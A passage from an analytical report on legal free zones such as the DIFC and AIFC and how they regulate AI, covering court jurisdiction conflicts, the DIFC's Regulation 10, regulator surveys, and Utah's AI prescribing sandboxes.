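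In 2016 the Ruler of Dubai created a joint committee to settle conflicts between the Dubai Courts and the DIFC Courts. In what seems to have been its first decision, the committee told the DIFC Courts to stop hearing a case about a 965-million-dirham award from a Dubai arbitration centre, according to The National's *Setback for DIFC Courts as a 'conduit jurisdiction'*. Its early rulings effectively stopped parties from using the DIFC Courts as a route to enforce domestic awards elsewhere in Dubai, but still let them do so with foreign awards, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Conflicts of jurisdiction resolved?*.

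A 2024 decree replaced the committee with the Conflicts of Jurisdiction Tribunal and made its rulings binding precedents. The tribunal has three members from each court system and a seventh from Dubai's Judicial Council, and the head of the mainland's highest court chairs it. The committee and the tribunal had together issued 82 decisions by June 2026.

One of them concerned an award of about $7.6 million to a company called Energen. The DIFC Courts recognised the award in July 2025 and froze the losing company's assets, while that company asked the mainland courts to annul it (DLA Piper, 2026). The tribunal sent the whole dispute to the mainland courts. Both companies belonged to another Dubai free zone, they had never agreed to use the DIFC Courts, and the assets were outside the DIFC.

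In April 2026 the tribunal decided that the DIFC Courts could recognise another award, this time from Singapore, but that the mainland courts would handle enforcement outside the zone, according to K&L Gates' *Dubai Confirms the Allocation of Jurisdiction* (2026). The Singapore company in the example could therefore still seek recognition in the DIFC Courts first, but it would need the mainland courts to enforce against the warehouse.

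The DIFC's own judges have read their powers more broadly. In *Orlagh v Orchid* (2026), a creditor who had won about 82 million dirhams in the mainland courts asked the DIFC Courts to question the debtor about its assets. The enforcement judge limited the questions to assets in the zone, but the Court of Appeal removed that limit in May. That may not settle the matter. According to Clyde & Co's *Information gathering, enforcement and jurisdiction* (2026), the tribunal has since had a case about whether such procedural powers can extend a court's jurisdiction over enforcement.

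Abu Dhabi avoided most of this conflict by ruling out conduit cases in its 2020 reforms. Its zone gave up some business in exchange for a simpler relationship with the mainland courts.

### Gazprom and the limits of the Astana court

Kazakhstan had not settled the question when a much larger case came before the AIFC Court. In June 2025 an arbitral tribunal seated in Switzerland ordered the Russian gas company Gazprom to pay Ukraine's Naftogaz for gas transit. With interest and costs, the debt came to more than $1.4 billion. Naftogaz asked the court to recognise the award, although neither company was a participant in the zone.

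In the AIFC Court's *National Joint Stock Company "Naftogaz of Ukraine" JSC v Gazprom PJSC* (2026), Justice Andrew Spink granted Naftogaz's request for recognition of an arbitral award on 15 May, before hearing from Gazprom. The English translation of the relevant provision on the AIFC's website covered awards "of arbitration courts in the Republic of Kazakhstan", but Naftogaz said the official text covered arbitral awards in general. Spink left that question open and relied on the zone's own arbitration regulations, which require recognition of awards regardless of where they were made. He gave Gazprom 14 days to challenge the order and suspended enforcement in the meantime.

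Without waiting for a challenge, Kazakhstan's justice minister, Erlan Sarsembayev, said that the country would not enforce the decision or serve as a "transit venue" for cases with no legal connection to it (The Moscow Times, *Kazakhstan Will Not Enforce $1.4Bln Naftogaz Arbitration Award Against Gazprom*, 2026). On 7 July another AIFC judge, Lord Faulks, cancelled the order (Abdykamit, *AIFC Court Cancels Order Allowing Naftogaz to Recover Gazprom Debt*, 2026).

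The sequence looks like political pressure but does not prove it. Spink had called his reasons preliminary, and the jurisdiction point was doubtful from the start. In *The AIFC Court, Gazprom v Naftogaz*, Zambrana-Tévar (2026) points out that the AIFC statute neither clearly grants nor forbids jurisdiction over unconnected foreign awards. He thinks the minister had a legitimate policy concern, but that the courts arguably had to decide the legal question. He adds that parliament could clarify the statute.

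Whatever the reason for the cancellation, the minister's statement showed that a zone can import a judge from London but still needs the host state's bailiffs to seize property outside the zone. Kahn-Freund's question about who holds power in the receiving country therefore applies to an enclave too, especially when a judgment would harm a powerful neighbour's company.

### Law for outsiders

Bantekas describes English law in these zones as a commodity, and he mostly approves. But if governments import law to attract foreign capital, they may be serving outsiders while ordinary citizens keep the old courts. The zones could even delay reform of the mainland courts. According to the theory behind the transplant effect, courts improve because their users demand it, and the mainland courts lose some of those users if the richest companies can take their disputes to an enclave.

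Defenders of the zones can reply that local people also use them. Most of the DIFC's voluntary cases are small claims, and many of its larger ones involve only parties based in the UAE. In the first half of 2026, the courts also registered 1,925 wills for non-Muslims, and their free legal advice programme helped 315 people.

The zones also seem to have had some influence outside their borders. Bantekas reports that Gulf law schools have hired English-speaking academics and now produce bilingual graduates, and that a 2018 federal arbitration law removed a technicality on which mainland judges had rejected awards. Dubai has also explored applying English common law in its other free zones, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Will common law boost Dubai's free zones appeal?*.

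The reply is convincing against the claim that only foreigners benefit, but less so about reform of the country as a whole. The Gulf's dependence on international trade could by itself explain the new arbitration law and the changes in legal education. Extending English law to more free zones would enlarge the enclaves without changing mainland law. Bantekas himself thinks it is too early to judge whether the transplants have had the social effects their founders wanted.

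### What it costs to import everything

Dubai's record is good evidence that a foreign legal system can work in an unlikely place if it comes with experienced judges, a capable regulator and willing users. Astana copied much of Dubai's design, but by 2022 its court had little important work. The comparison suggests that users are the hardest part to import, though Dubai also had a 14-year head start and a much larger financial market.

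The host state has to pay for a second set of courts and regulators, and must keep recruiting abroad until enough local people have the experience. It also has to accept that foreign judges will sometimes rule against its interests. The boundary between the two systems needs continual attention, as the 82 decisions in Dubai show.

Commercial law is also unusually well suited to this method. Companies signing a contract can agree to use the zone's courts, and the zone can recruit from the many retired English and Australian judges with decades of experience in contract disputes. An AI law has to protect people such as rejected job applicants, who seldom choose the court or the law. No government can yet hire judges or inspectors who have enforced the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, because those duties have not taken effect.

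## AI rules inside the zones

The financial free zones had no established body of AI law to import, so they mostly extended their existing laws, especially on data protection. The most specific result is Regulation 10 of the DIFC's data protection regulations, in force since 1 September 2023 according to Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023). The EU's AI Act entered into force eleven months later.

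### Whoever benefits is responsible

Regulation 10, reproduced in AGORA's *DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous machine-based systems that can process personal data and produce output from it. It does not cover software that forecasts oil prices from market data, even if a wrong forecast could do great harm.

A deployer is anyone under whose authority or for whose benefit a system runs, or who benefits from its output. An operator is a provider that runs or supervises the system on a deployer's instructions. The regulation treats the deployer as a data controller and the operator as a data processor. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor processes the data on the controller's behalf.

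If a bank in the zone uses a credit-scoring model run by a software company, the bank is the deployer and therefore the controller, even if the software company made every decision about the data. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) explains that the rule places accountability on the visible organisations that authorise or benefit from a system. Involving a loan officer in the decisions would not take the model outside Regulation 10, which also covers semi-autonomous systems, though in Vietnam it could take the model out of the high-risk class.

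When applicants first use the bank's website, the bank or the software company must tell them clearly about any processing that no human starts or directs, and how it affects their data rights. The notice must also describe the purposes of the processing, the output and its use, the built-in safeguards, and the codes or certifications on which the design is based. Companies can cite principles from bodies such as the OECD, UNESCO or the US standards institute NIST. The DIFC could therefore start without technical standards of its own, although citing a code does not prove that a company follows it.

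An applicant can ask for more, including an assessment of the risk of unjust bias and evidence of any algorithm that flags potentially discriminatory processing for human help. This is a strange safeguard to rely on, because software can flag only the bias it can detect. The company can black out trade secrets in what it gives her, but the zone's data protection commissioner can demand the full version.

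Regulation 10 also requires humans to define or approve the purposes for which a system uses data, or to set the principles and limits within which the system defines its own. If the bank's model began using loan applications to predict who would buy insurance, the bank would need to show that somebody had approved this use or that it fell within those limits. The rule will be harder to apply to AI agents, which break a task into their own steps, because a new step can be hard to distinguish from a new purpose.

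Systems that may affect people must be designed to be ethical, fair, transparent, secure and accountable. The first two principles overlap, since the regulation explains "ethical" largely as the absence of bias. Transparency is more concrete, because the company must be able to explain the processing in non-technical terms.

### A ban until certification exists

The strictest duties apply to one kind of "high-risk processing" in the DIFC's data protection law. This is processing with new technologies or methods that materially increase the risk to people's security or rights, or make those rights harder to exercise. Nobody may use an AI system commercially for such processing unless four conditions are met:

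- The commissioner has established audit and certification requirements for such systems.
- The system complies with them.
- Humans have defined or approved all its purposes, so it may not set any for itself.
- The deployer or operator has appointed an autonomous systems officer, whose role resembles that of a data protection officer under the GDPR.

The EU responded to missing standards by postponing the duties, but under the first condition of Regulation 10, the activity is illegal until the requirements exist. The DIFC has since added an accreditation and certification framework, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI to be embedded into DIFC law, regulation and infrastructure*, so companies now have a way to meet the conditions.

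Whether the bank's model needs a certificate depends on how much new risk its technology creates. The DIFC's law lists extensive automated profiling as a separate kind of high-risk processing, and the certification rule does not refer to that kind. A bank that uses a conventional scoring formula could therefore argue that it needs no certificate. That argument would be weaker for a bank that replaced the formula with a model nobody could explain.

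People can complain to the commissioner about the outcome of a system's processing. Since July 2025 they have also had a private right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the data law or regulations, according to Kennedys' *The Dubai International Financial Centre amends the Data Protection Law*. A rejected applicant does not have to wait for the commissioner to act, but she would still have to prove her loss.

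There is little evidence on enforcement. *Dubai's DIFC Tightens AI Data Rules as Regulation 10 Enters Full Enforcement* (2026), published by the technology website Noqta, gives 1 January 2026 as the compliance deadline and reports fines starting at $25,000 per violation. This suggests that the second step of taking hold is well advanced, but it does not establish the third, application in real cases.

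### What came from Europe

Kennedys describes the DIFC's data protection law as modelled on the GDPR, so much of Regulation 10 is clearly European in origin. Its link to the AI Act is less certain, because the Act was still a draft in 2023 and any resemblance may come from older international work that both texts drew on.

| Part of Regulation 10 | Closest relative | What the DIFC changed |
|---|---|---|
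| Controllers, processors and impact assessments | GDPR | Benefiting from a system is enough to make an organisation the controller |
| Autonomous systems officer | The GDPR's data protection officer | The role concerns high-risk AI processing |
| Deployers and providers | Drafts of the AI Act | An "operator" works for a deployer; in the AI Act the word covers everyone from providers to importers |
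| Certification before high-risk use | The AI Act's conformity assessment | The trigger is new risk from the technology, with no list of uses such as recruitment |
| Definition of a system, and the design principles | OECD principles | The definition includes systems that set their own purposes |
| Limits on purposes a system sets for itself | No close European model | Apparently new |
| Evidence of an algorithm that seeks human help | No close European model | Apparently new |

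Regulation 10 supplements the zone's data law, and the same commissioner applies both. It therefore had an existing regulator, unlike most of the national AI laws based on risk tiers. But because it is tied to data law, it does little for people whose injuries don't involve personal data. It also has no general list of banned practices, no duties specific to general-purpose models and no risk tiers.

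### Mostly guidance in the other zones

ADGM has no comparable rule in the list of AI measures that the World Alliance of International Financial Centers, an association of bodies that promote such centres, compiled from its members (WAIFC, 2026). The list's entry for ADGM includes the zone's 2021 data protection regulations, which are binding but not specific to AI, and guidance on information technology risk from November 2024. Financial firms there can also consult guidelines on new technologies that the UAE's financial regulators, including those of ADGM and the DIFC, published in 2021. A bank in ADGM therefore has binding duties when handling applicants' data, but only guidance on much of what Regulation 10 makes compulsory.

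The World Alliance of International Financial Centers lists only national measures for the Qatar Financial Centre (QFC): Qatar's data privacy law, guidelines from the National Cybersecurity Agency and AI rules from the central bank. The list is a poor guide to what binds a company in the zone, because it omits the QFC's own 2021 data protection regulations and because the QFC's regulator, not the central bank, supervises firms licensed there.

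The AIFC did not take part in the survey. Its data protection regulations, which date from 2017, apply to AI systems that process personal data, but they are general rules, not an AI regime like the DIFC's.

WAIFC conducted the survey in 2025, and ADGM led the work on the report. The report counts 12 centres but describes 13, because Poland appears only in some parts. All respondents said firms in their centres were using AI, mainly for tasks such as fraud detection, compliance and portfolio management. Most centres had data protection laws that covered AI, but few had laws specific to it. No respondent thought existing rules were sufficient to deal with breaches caused by AI failures. For these, most would rely on data protection, consumer protection or risk-management rules. Few centres required human oversight of all AI use.

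The report doesn't give numbers for "most" and "few". The bodies that answered have an interest in making their centres look modern, so their admission about gaps in the rules is more credible than their enthusiasm about adoption. The entries for Malta and Busan include the EU's AI Act and Korea's AI Basic Act respectively, because neither centre has a separate legal system that could exclude the general law.

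### What the Dubai regulator found

The data protection commissioner is responsible for Regulation 10. Banks and other financial firms in the DIFC also answer to the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), which regulates how they manage risk without setting separate rules for each technology. DFSA (2025) surveyed these firms in June 2025 and compared their answers with those from a similar survey in 2024.

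| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 544 (83%) | 661 (88%) |
| Firms using AI | 177 (33%) | 345 (52%) |
| Firms using generative AI | 119 | 317 |
| AI deployed across a considerable share of a business area | 41 | 121 |
| AI critical to at least one business area | 17 | 29 |
| Firms citing a lack of board understanding | 20 | 53 |
| Firms citing a lack of interest in AI | 189 | 96 |

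The response rate is high enough that non-response can't explain much of the growth. Most uses were still internal, in areas such as human resources, legal work and compliance. Many firms were only testing the technology, and they mostly relied on outside developers.

In the DFSA's 2025 survey, 72 of the firms using AI (21%) had no clear accountability for it. The DFSA gives no comparable figure for 2024, so it is unclear whether this share has fallen. The main governance challenge changed from a lack of knowledge in 2024 to a lack of regulatory guidance in 2025, which 255 firms named.

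Some of the report's figures conflict. It puts the share of firms with a governance framework at 60% in one place and 70% in another. Among firms where AI was critical to a business area, the share without a framework is 26% in the text and 38% in the chart. The chart is more likely to be right, because 38% of the 29 firms is 11, while no whole number of firms comes to 26%. If so, more than a third of these firms had no framework for governing AI. Firms were reporting on themselves to their own regulator, so the real gaps could be larger.

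In a survey, 526 firms said they wanted the DFSA to explain how existing rules apply to AI, and 459 wanted papers on practical uses and governance. More than half of all respondents also wanted new AI-specific rules in the DIFC. Regulation 10, a data rule, had been in effect for almost two years by then, but evidently had not answered all their questions about financial supervision. The DFSA's later paper, *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), discusses how firms can control AI agents and recover from cyberattacks, but it is expressly not regulatory guidance or DFSA policy.

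### The plan for an "AI-native" centre

On 21 April 2026 the DIFC announced that it would become the world's first "AI-native" financial centre. In the Dubai Media Office announcement, its chief executive, Arif Amiri, promised to build AI into the zone's law, regulation, training and buildings. He forecast that this would generate $3.5 billion in economic value and 25,000 jobs.

Most unusually, the DIFC plans to formally recognise humans, AI agents and robots as participants in financial activity, according to Fast Company Middle East. It is developing a register of agents and rules on liability and dispute resolution.

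Legal recognition could mean a register that works like number plates, which help to identify a car's owner but do not make the car liable for an accident. That would fit Regulation 10, under which, according to Mayer Brown, systems acting with a deployer's authority "draw liability back" to the deployer. Alternatively, the law could make an agent liable in its own right. An investor who lost money to a faulty trading agent would then need to know whether the agent had any assets or insurance, and the company behind it might escape a claim that it would have to pay today. The DIFC has not announced which it intends.

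The zone also plans to develop and sell governance tools that other jurisdictions can adopt. Pinsent Masons quotes its aim to "export AI governance software and trained talent to the Global South". The zone, which imported most of its own law, would then become a source system itself. Software that produces notices and registers is easy to move, but a country without a commissioner to check them would get only the documents. A government considering the software should first ask how many certificates, complaints and penalties Regulation 10 has produced.

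The DIFC has started carrying out the plan in its own offices, where employees already work with specialised AI agents, according to Al Bawaba's *DIFC to become the world's first AI Native financial centre*. The law has changed more slowly. In June 2026 the DIFC began consulting on changes to its data protection regulations, which Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy* (2026) describes as refinements. The changes would add safety, including physical safety, to the design principles and require more technical expertise of autonomous systems officers. A new Regulation 11 would let the commissioner recognise outside certification schemes, so a company with a suitable foreign certificate might not have to repeat the process in Dubai. The proposals would not change how deployers and operators share responsibility.

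| Measure | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Regulation 10 | In force since September 2023 |
| Private right to compensation | In force since July 2025 |
| Safety principle and Regulation 11 | Consultation closed on 18 July 2026; still awaiting enactment in August |
| Register and legal recognition of AI agents | Announced in April 2026 |
| Export of governance tools | A stated aim |

In late October, Amiri told the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan that the DIFC was still working to create a jurisdiction where people, AI agents and robots work side by side. He pointed to Regulation 10 as AI-specific law already in force.

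### Which national laws cross the boundary

The DIFC and the AIFC start from opposite presumptions about whether national law applies in the zone. A small company that sells a model for scoring loan applicants could therefore be bound by national AI law or not, depending partly on where it registers.

A company that registers in the DIFC is exempt from federal civil and commercial law. A new federal decree-law on financial free zones keeps this exemption, according to a state news agency report in Al Bayan on 29 November 2026. Under the decree-law, federal civil or commercial law applies in a zone only if a federal provision expressly applies it there or the zone's own legislation adopts it.

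Federal financial laws show that lawmakers can either exempt the financial free zones or cover companies incorporated there. The new central bank law does not apply in the zones, as Hadef & Partners' *UAE Market Insights* notes. But the capital markets law expressly covers companies incorporated in the DIFC or ADGM when they offer or trade their securities in the UAE, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *UAE Capital Markets Overhaul 2026* (2026). If the scoring company sold its shares to mainland investors, that law would apply despite the company's address in the zone.

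There is little federal AI law for the zone to be exempt from. The federal measures on WAIFC's list for the DIFC are mostly policies, principles and guidelines. The only statute, the 2021 data protection law, exempts companies in any free zone that has its own data protection legislation. The company would therefore follow Regulation 10 and treat the federal AI charter as guidance.

That could change. Thomson Reuters' *UAE Legal Developments* (2026) lists a new federal authority for AI and data among its second-quarter developments. If the UAE passed a general AI statute, lawyers might disagree about whether duties such as risk assessment were commercial law or public regulation. Drafters could prevent this dispute by stating in the statute whether it applied in the zones.

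If the company registers in the AIFC instead, Kazakhstan's AI law probably binds it. Under the zone's founding statute, Kazakh law still applies to matters that neither the statute nor the zone's own rules regulate. The AIFC's data protection regulations cover how the company handles applicants' data, but not how it must classify an AI system or which AI practices are forbidden. On those points the company should expect to follow the national law, including the test based on what would happen if the model failed. The AIFC might be able to displace some of these duties by adopting its own AI rules, but if it regulated only one part of the subject, such as data, the rest of the national law would still apply.

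The company's customers can also be outside the zone. DIFC data law covers companies incorporated in the zone even when they process data elsewhere, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates*. A loan applicant in mainland Dubai could therefore have a claim under Regulation 10 against the DIFC company that scored her.

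## Enclaves as testbeds: when a trial teaches the rest of the country something

If a loan applicant in mainland Dubai claimed against a DIFC company under Regulation 10, federal officials could also see whether the rule had helped her and what it had cost the company, and consider adopting it for the whole country. Governments often justify special rules for a few firms as a way to gather such evidence. The US state of Utah, for example, suspends some of its rules for individual AI products mainly for this purpose, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But a zone or sandbox can operate for years without producing evidence that a legislature could use.

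### What a trial has to record

Suppose a government wants to know whether banks can safely reject loan applications without a loan officer, and lets five banks in its financial zone try it for a year. Officials have to decide before the trial what they will measure and what result would count as failure, such as a certain share of wrongful rejections. Otherwise, they can pick whichever figure looks best afterwards.

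They also need to compare the software with loan officers. They could know that 4% of the software's rejections are wrong without knowing whether officers would do better or worse with similar applicants. The fairest method would be to assign applications at random to the software or an officer.

Somebody has to record harm, including harm to people who never complain. A rejected loan applicant seldom knows that the software made a mistake, so the regulator would have to re-examine a sample of rejections. It should then publish the results, because the banks and the officials who approved the trial both have reasons to make it look successful. A zone's regulator usually cannot change national law, so the results also have to reach a parliament or ministry that can change it and is willing to read them.

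A sandbox meets these conditions more easily than a free zone, because it has an end date, when somebody must decide what happens next. Regulation 10 has no end date, so the DIFC could keep it for decades without judging whether it works.

### Better sites and extra money

Even a well-recorded trial can mislead. The five banks may be the best-run in the country, with richer-than-average customers who are used to applying online. The regulator may answer their questions within a day, and a minister who has promised success may find them extra money. A small rural lender would have none of these advantages when the rule became national.

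The most extensive evidence on this problem comes from China, where the central government has tested policies in selected places since the 1980s before deciding whether to adopt them nationwide. It tests some of them in experimental zones, which have wide discretion to try several policies together. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to build a database of 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020.

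More than 80% of the experiments took place in sites economically better off than the places left out. Career incentives and patronage explain nearly half of this bias. Local politicians with good prospects of promotion were more likely to take part, and ministers' political ties influenced which sites they chose.

Wang and Yang also compared local government spending before and during a trial, in trial sites and elsewhere, and in the policy's field and others. During a trial, local governments spent almost 5% more in the policy's field. The increase did not recur when the policy became national.

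The central government did not fully correct for either bias. A policy was more likely to become national if its trial site happened to receive a windfall from land sales during the experiment, although the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's merits. After national adoption, places that resembled the trial sites benefited more than others. The journal version, Wang and Yang (2025), reports the same problems of selected sites, extra effort and misread results. Ministries rarely cancelled failed experiments openly and usually just stopped extending them, which makes it harder for others to learn from the failures.

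These experiments tested government policies in cities and counties, so the percentages do not apply directly to AI companies in a sandbox. The incentives are similar, though, because regulators and companies both want the trial to succeed. The bias is not inevitable, since Wang and Yang cite research that found little of it among the American states that pioneer new policies. But a financial free zone is about as unrepresentative a site as a government could choose, because its founders designed it to differ from the rest of the country.

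### What the British sandbox study measured

Financial technology sandboxes are older than AI sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority started the first in 2015, and more than 50 countries had followed by 2020. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli et al., 2020) was the first evaluation of whether sandboxes help firms raise capital. It used data on the money that British financial technology firms raised between 2014 and 2019. Because firms entered the sandbox at different times, the study could compare changes in their funding with those at similar firms that had not joined.

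After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital and were 50% more likely to raise any. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. The effect on funding was strongest for small and young firms, and more of the money came from foreign and first-time investors, who would have known least about the companies. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less guidance from the regulator.

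This is fairly good evidence that the sandbox helped the firms in it. The regulator chose which firms to admit, so some of the difference may reflect its skill at picking promising companies, but the comparison over time reduces that problem. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found evidence of positive externalities, or benefits to non-participants. If firms outside the sandbox gained too, comparing them with participants would understate the sandbox's total effect.

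Fundraising does not measure what the regulator learned. Investors may trust a company because the authority admitted it, whether or not its product later harms customers. A trial that showed a product was dangerous and led the company to withdraw it would look like a failure in the funding data, although the regulator would have learned a great deal. To measure that learning, researchers would have to find out which rules the authority changed, confirmed or abandoned because of the trials, and whether customers were better off afterwards.

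### Bitcoin leaves the Astana zone

Kazakhstan used to allow transactions in unbacked digital assets, such as bitcoin, only in the AIFC zone. In November 2025 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed a law that allows them nationwide, according to Asia-Plus' *Kazakh leader signs landmark AI law and expands digital asset regulations*. He signed the country's AI law at the same time.

This order of events is consistent with using the zone as a testbed, but it does not show that results from the zone caused the change. Asia-Plus gives no reason for the change. The government may have found that customers in the zone came to little harm. It may equally have decided that people were trading elsewhere anyway, or wanted the business and tax revenue. The restriction may not even have been a trial, because a government can also use a zone to contain something it considers risky.

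The documents behind the bill could help distinguish between these explanations. If the zone's results mattered, the documents would probably include figures on fraud, customer losses and failed exchanges, and the law would probably keep the safeguards that had worked. Estimates of illegal trading would instead suggest that the government had given up on the restriction.

Even excellent results from the AIFC might not have held in the rest of Kazakhstan, because companies in the zone answered to its own regulator, while someone who buys bitcoin from a company in a provincial town relies on national authorities and ordinary courts. The case is good evidence that a permission can spread from a zone to its host state, but it does little to show that the host state learned from the zone.

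### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

The most informative AI trials so far are in Utah. Although the state is not an enclave, it has a similar legal problem because it can exempt a company from its own rules but not from federal law.

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office and the agency that normally enforces a state rule can sign an agreement that relaxes the rule for one product for up to 12 months. The office can extend the agreement twice, by up to a year each time. In 2024 and 2025 it made agreements with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health app for teenagers, and Dentacor, whose software helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

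Its best-known trial began in January 2026 with the company Doctronic. A patient who needs to renew a prescription for a chronic condition proves her identity online. A chatbot then asks about her health, side effects and other medicines, and checks a national pharmacy database. It can either renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refer her to a doctor. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

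The trial has three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, the software sends renewals itself and a physician reviews them soon afterwards. In the third, physicians check only a random sample. The company must meet numerical benchmarks and get the office's approval before it enters the second phase.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its software and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and none was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

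The state then released figures for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises them but does not give the number of cases.

| What the software did | Share of requests | What the physician thought |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended a renewal | 72% | Agreed in 91% of these cases; wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in 9% |
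| Referred the patient to a physician | 28% | Agreed in 69% of these cases; found the software too cautious in 31% |

Multiplying 72% by 9% gives about 6.5%, so in roughly one request in fifteen, the software would have renewed a medicine when the physician wanted to know more first. In the second phase, those renewals would reach the pharmacy before any doctor saw them.

Before these figures came out, the state had cited Doctronic's own data, in which the software matched doctors in more than 99% of cases (Axios, *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, 2026). The company may have measured agreement differently or had easier cases. Either way, the lower figure is a good argument for running a trial before changing the law.

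### What agreement with doctors leaves out

The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. The reviewing physicians in Utah judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might make the same mistake and approve the renewal, which would count as agreement.

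A comparison with ordinary care would help, because doctors also disagree with each other. In its guidance for applicants, *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to publish quarterly reports comparing the AI's disagreement rate with a measured rate between human reviewers. TechTarget's summary of the five-month results includes no such baseline, so it is hard to say whether 9% is high.

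The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy discussed ordinary care in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May after critics asked why the software could renew medicines without a patient's full medical record. The office pointed out that busy clinics often approve renewals with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may already give emergency refills from a dispensing record. Requiring a full record would also exclude some of the people the trial was meant to help. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

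The memorandum acknowledges that doctors and pharmacists who meet a patient in person can notice things that don't come through in a text conversation, and that a full history matters most for chronic illness, which Doctronic's patients have. It also notes an "unknown self-selection bias in users". Patients who choose a chatbot may be healthier than average, or may have put off seeing a doctor for years. Until the office knows which, it cannot predict how the software would perform for everyone in Utah.

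As a compromise, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note why any patients refused. Those reasons would make the trial more useful because they could show who was using the service and what kept medical records from moving between providers.

### Doctors change the terms

The trial's supervision was disputed from the beginning. A five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the trial, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it heard about the agreement only after the state signed it. Eleven of the licensing board's 14 members wanted the state to suspend the trial.

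The state refused a day later. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials answered that physicians were still checking every renewal and that the state had no financial interest in any company. That is a reasonable defence of the first phase, but the board was largely concerned about what would follow it. The state invited the board to examine the data and comment on new proposals, and a working group from the board now meets the office regularly.

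The criticism led to changes. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly questioned several of the roughly 190 drugs on Doctronic's list, and the May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The office has since removed it, along with butalbital, a sedative used in headache medicines. The memorandum also objected to a clause in which Doctronic denied liability for medical malpractice, and the office now says that participants may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

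The office also raised the threshold for entering the second phase. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one for each medicine on the list. It now needs 250 in each group of medicines before that group can advance. Even 250 is a small number for detecting rare harm. Under a common statistical rule, if a harm never occurs in n cases, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 250 cases, that limit is 1.2%.

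Experts who read the published drug list seem to have prompted the removal of flecainide, since the office had reported no serious injury. Publishing the list was therefore useful before the trial had produced much data.

### The acne trial

On 5 October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system from Nolla Health start new treatments. Adults with mild or moderate acne send pictures of their faces and answer questions in an app. The app costs from $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The software can choose only from preapproved creams and other skin treatments. It must reject or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

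Physicians approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the software issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that these reviews are daily, and that a physician then checks a sample each week. The office describes longer intervals for these two stages, with weekly reviews followed by monthly samples of at least 10% of prescriptions.

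To advance from the first stage, the software must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and must never miss a rule that should have excluded a patient. These criteria give the trial a clear question and define failure, but the 95% threshold is close to the company's starting point, since Nolla says clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations before the trial. Doctronic's experience is a reason to treat that figure with caution.

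The office says that two independent physicians must review each prescription in the first stage. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Nolla's chief medical adviser is also one of the physicians overseeing the trial. The later reviews would be more convincing if nobody on that team worked for the company. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026), published the day the acne trial was announced, reports that Utah is bringing in outside evaluators for its new medical trials.

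The benchmarks also don't measure whether the acne clears up. Utah could find out by randomly assigning some applicants to a human doctor online and comparing both groups after three months. If the trial goes well, it will support a rule about acne creams for adults, but it will provide little evidence about blood thinners. If none of the first 500 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

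Federal law may limit what Utah can do with the results. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state sandbox cannot waive federal requirements, and asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration. Doctronic's executives would not tell ABC News whether they had sought the agency's permission.

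### Has Utah changed its law?

The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cannot change a general rule itself, but it reports to the legislature before 30 November each year and can recommend new laws. It has also studied the state's wider need for regulation alongside the trials, as *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) described in September.

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, which the office supported, is the closest thing to a rule that came out of a trial. The law protects users' personal information and requires a chatbot to disclose that it is one. The office had started working with ElizaChat shortly before the law passed, so that work may have informed it, but the app had little time to produce results. The office's list of recent laws includes none on prescribing. The legislature's early 2027 session will be its first real opportunity to use the results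 on prescription renewals.

Some other states have not waited for the acne trial's results. ABC News reported that by July 2026 lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho had introduced bills to license AI medical services, and Texas and Wyoming were also waiving rules for AI companies. This resembles the rapid copying that McNicholas and Crum found in data protection law. An Idaho legislator who waited for the trial to end in October 2027 would have much better evidence.

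### Europe and Vietnam

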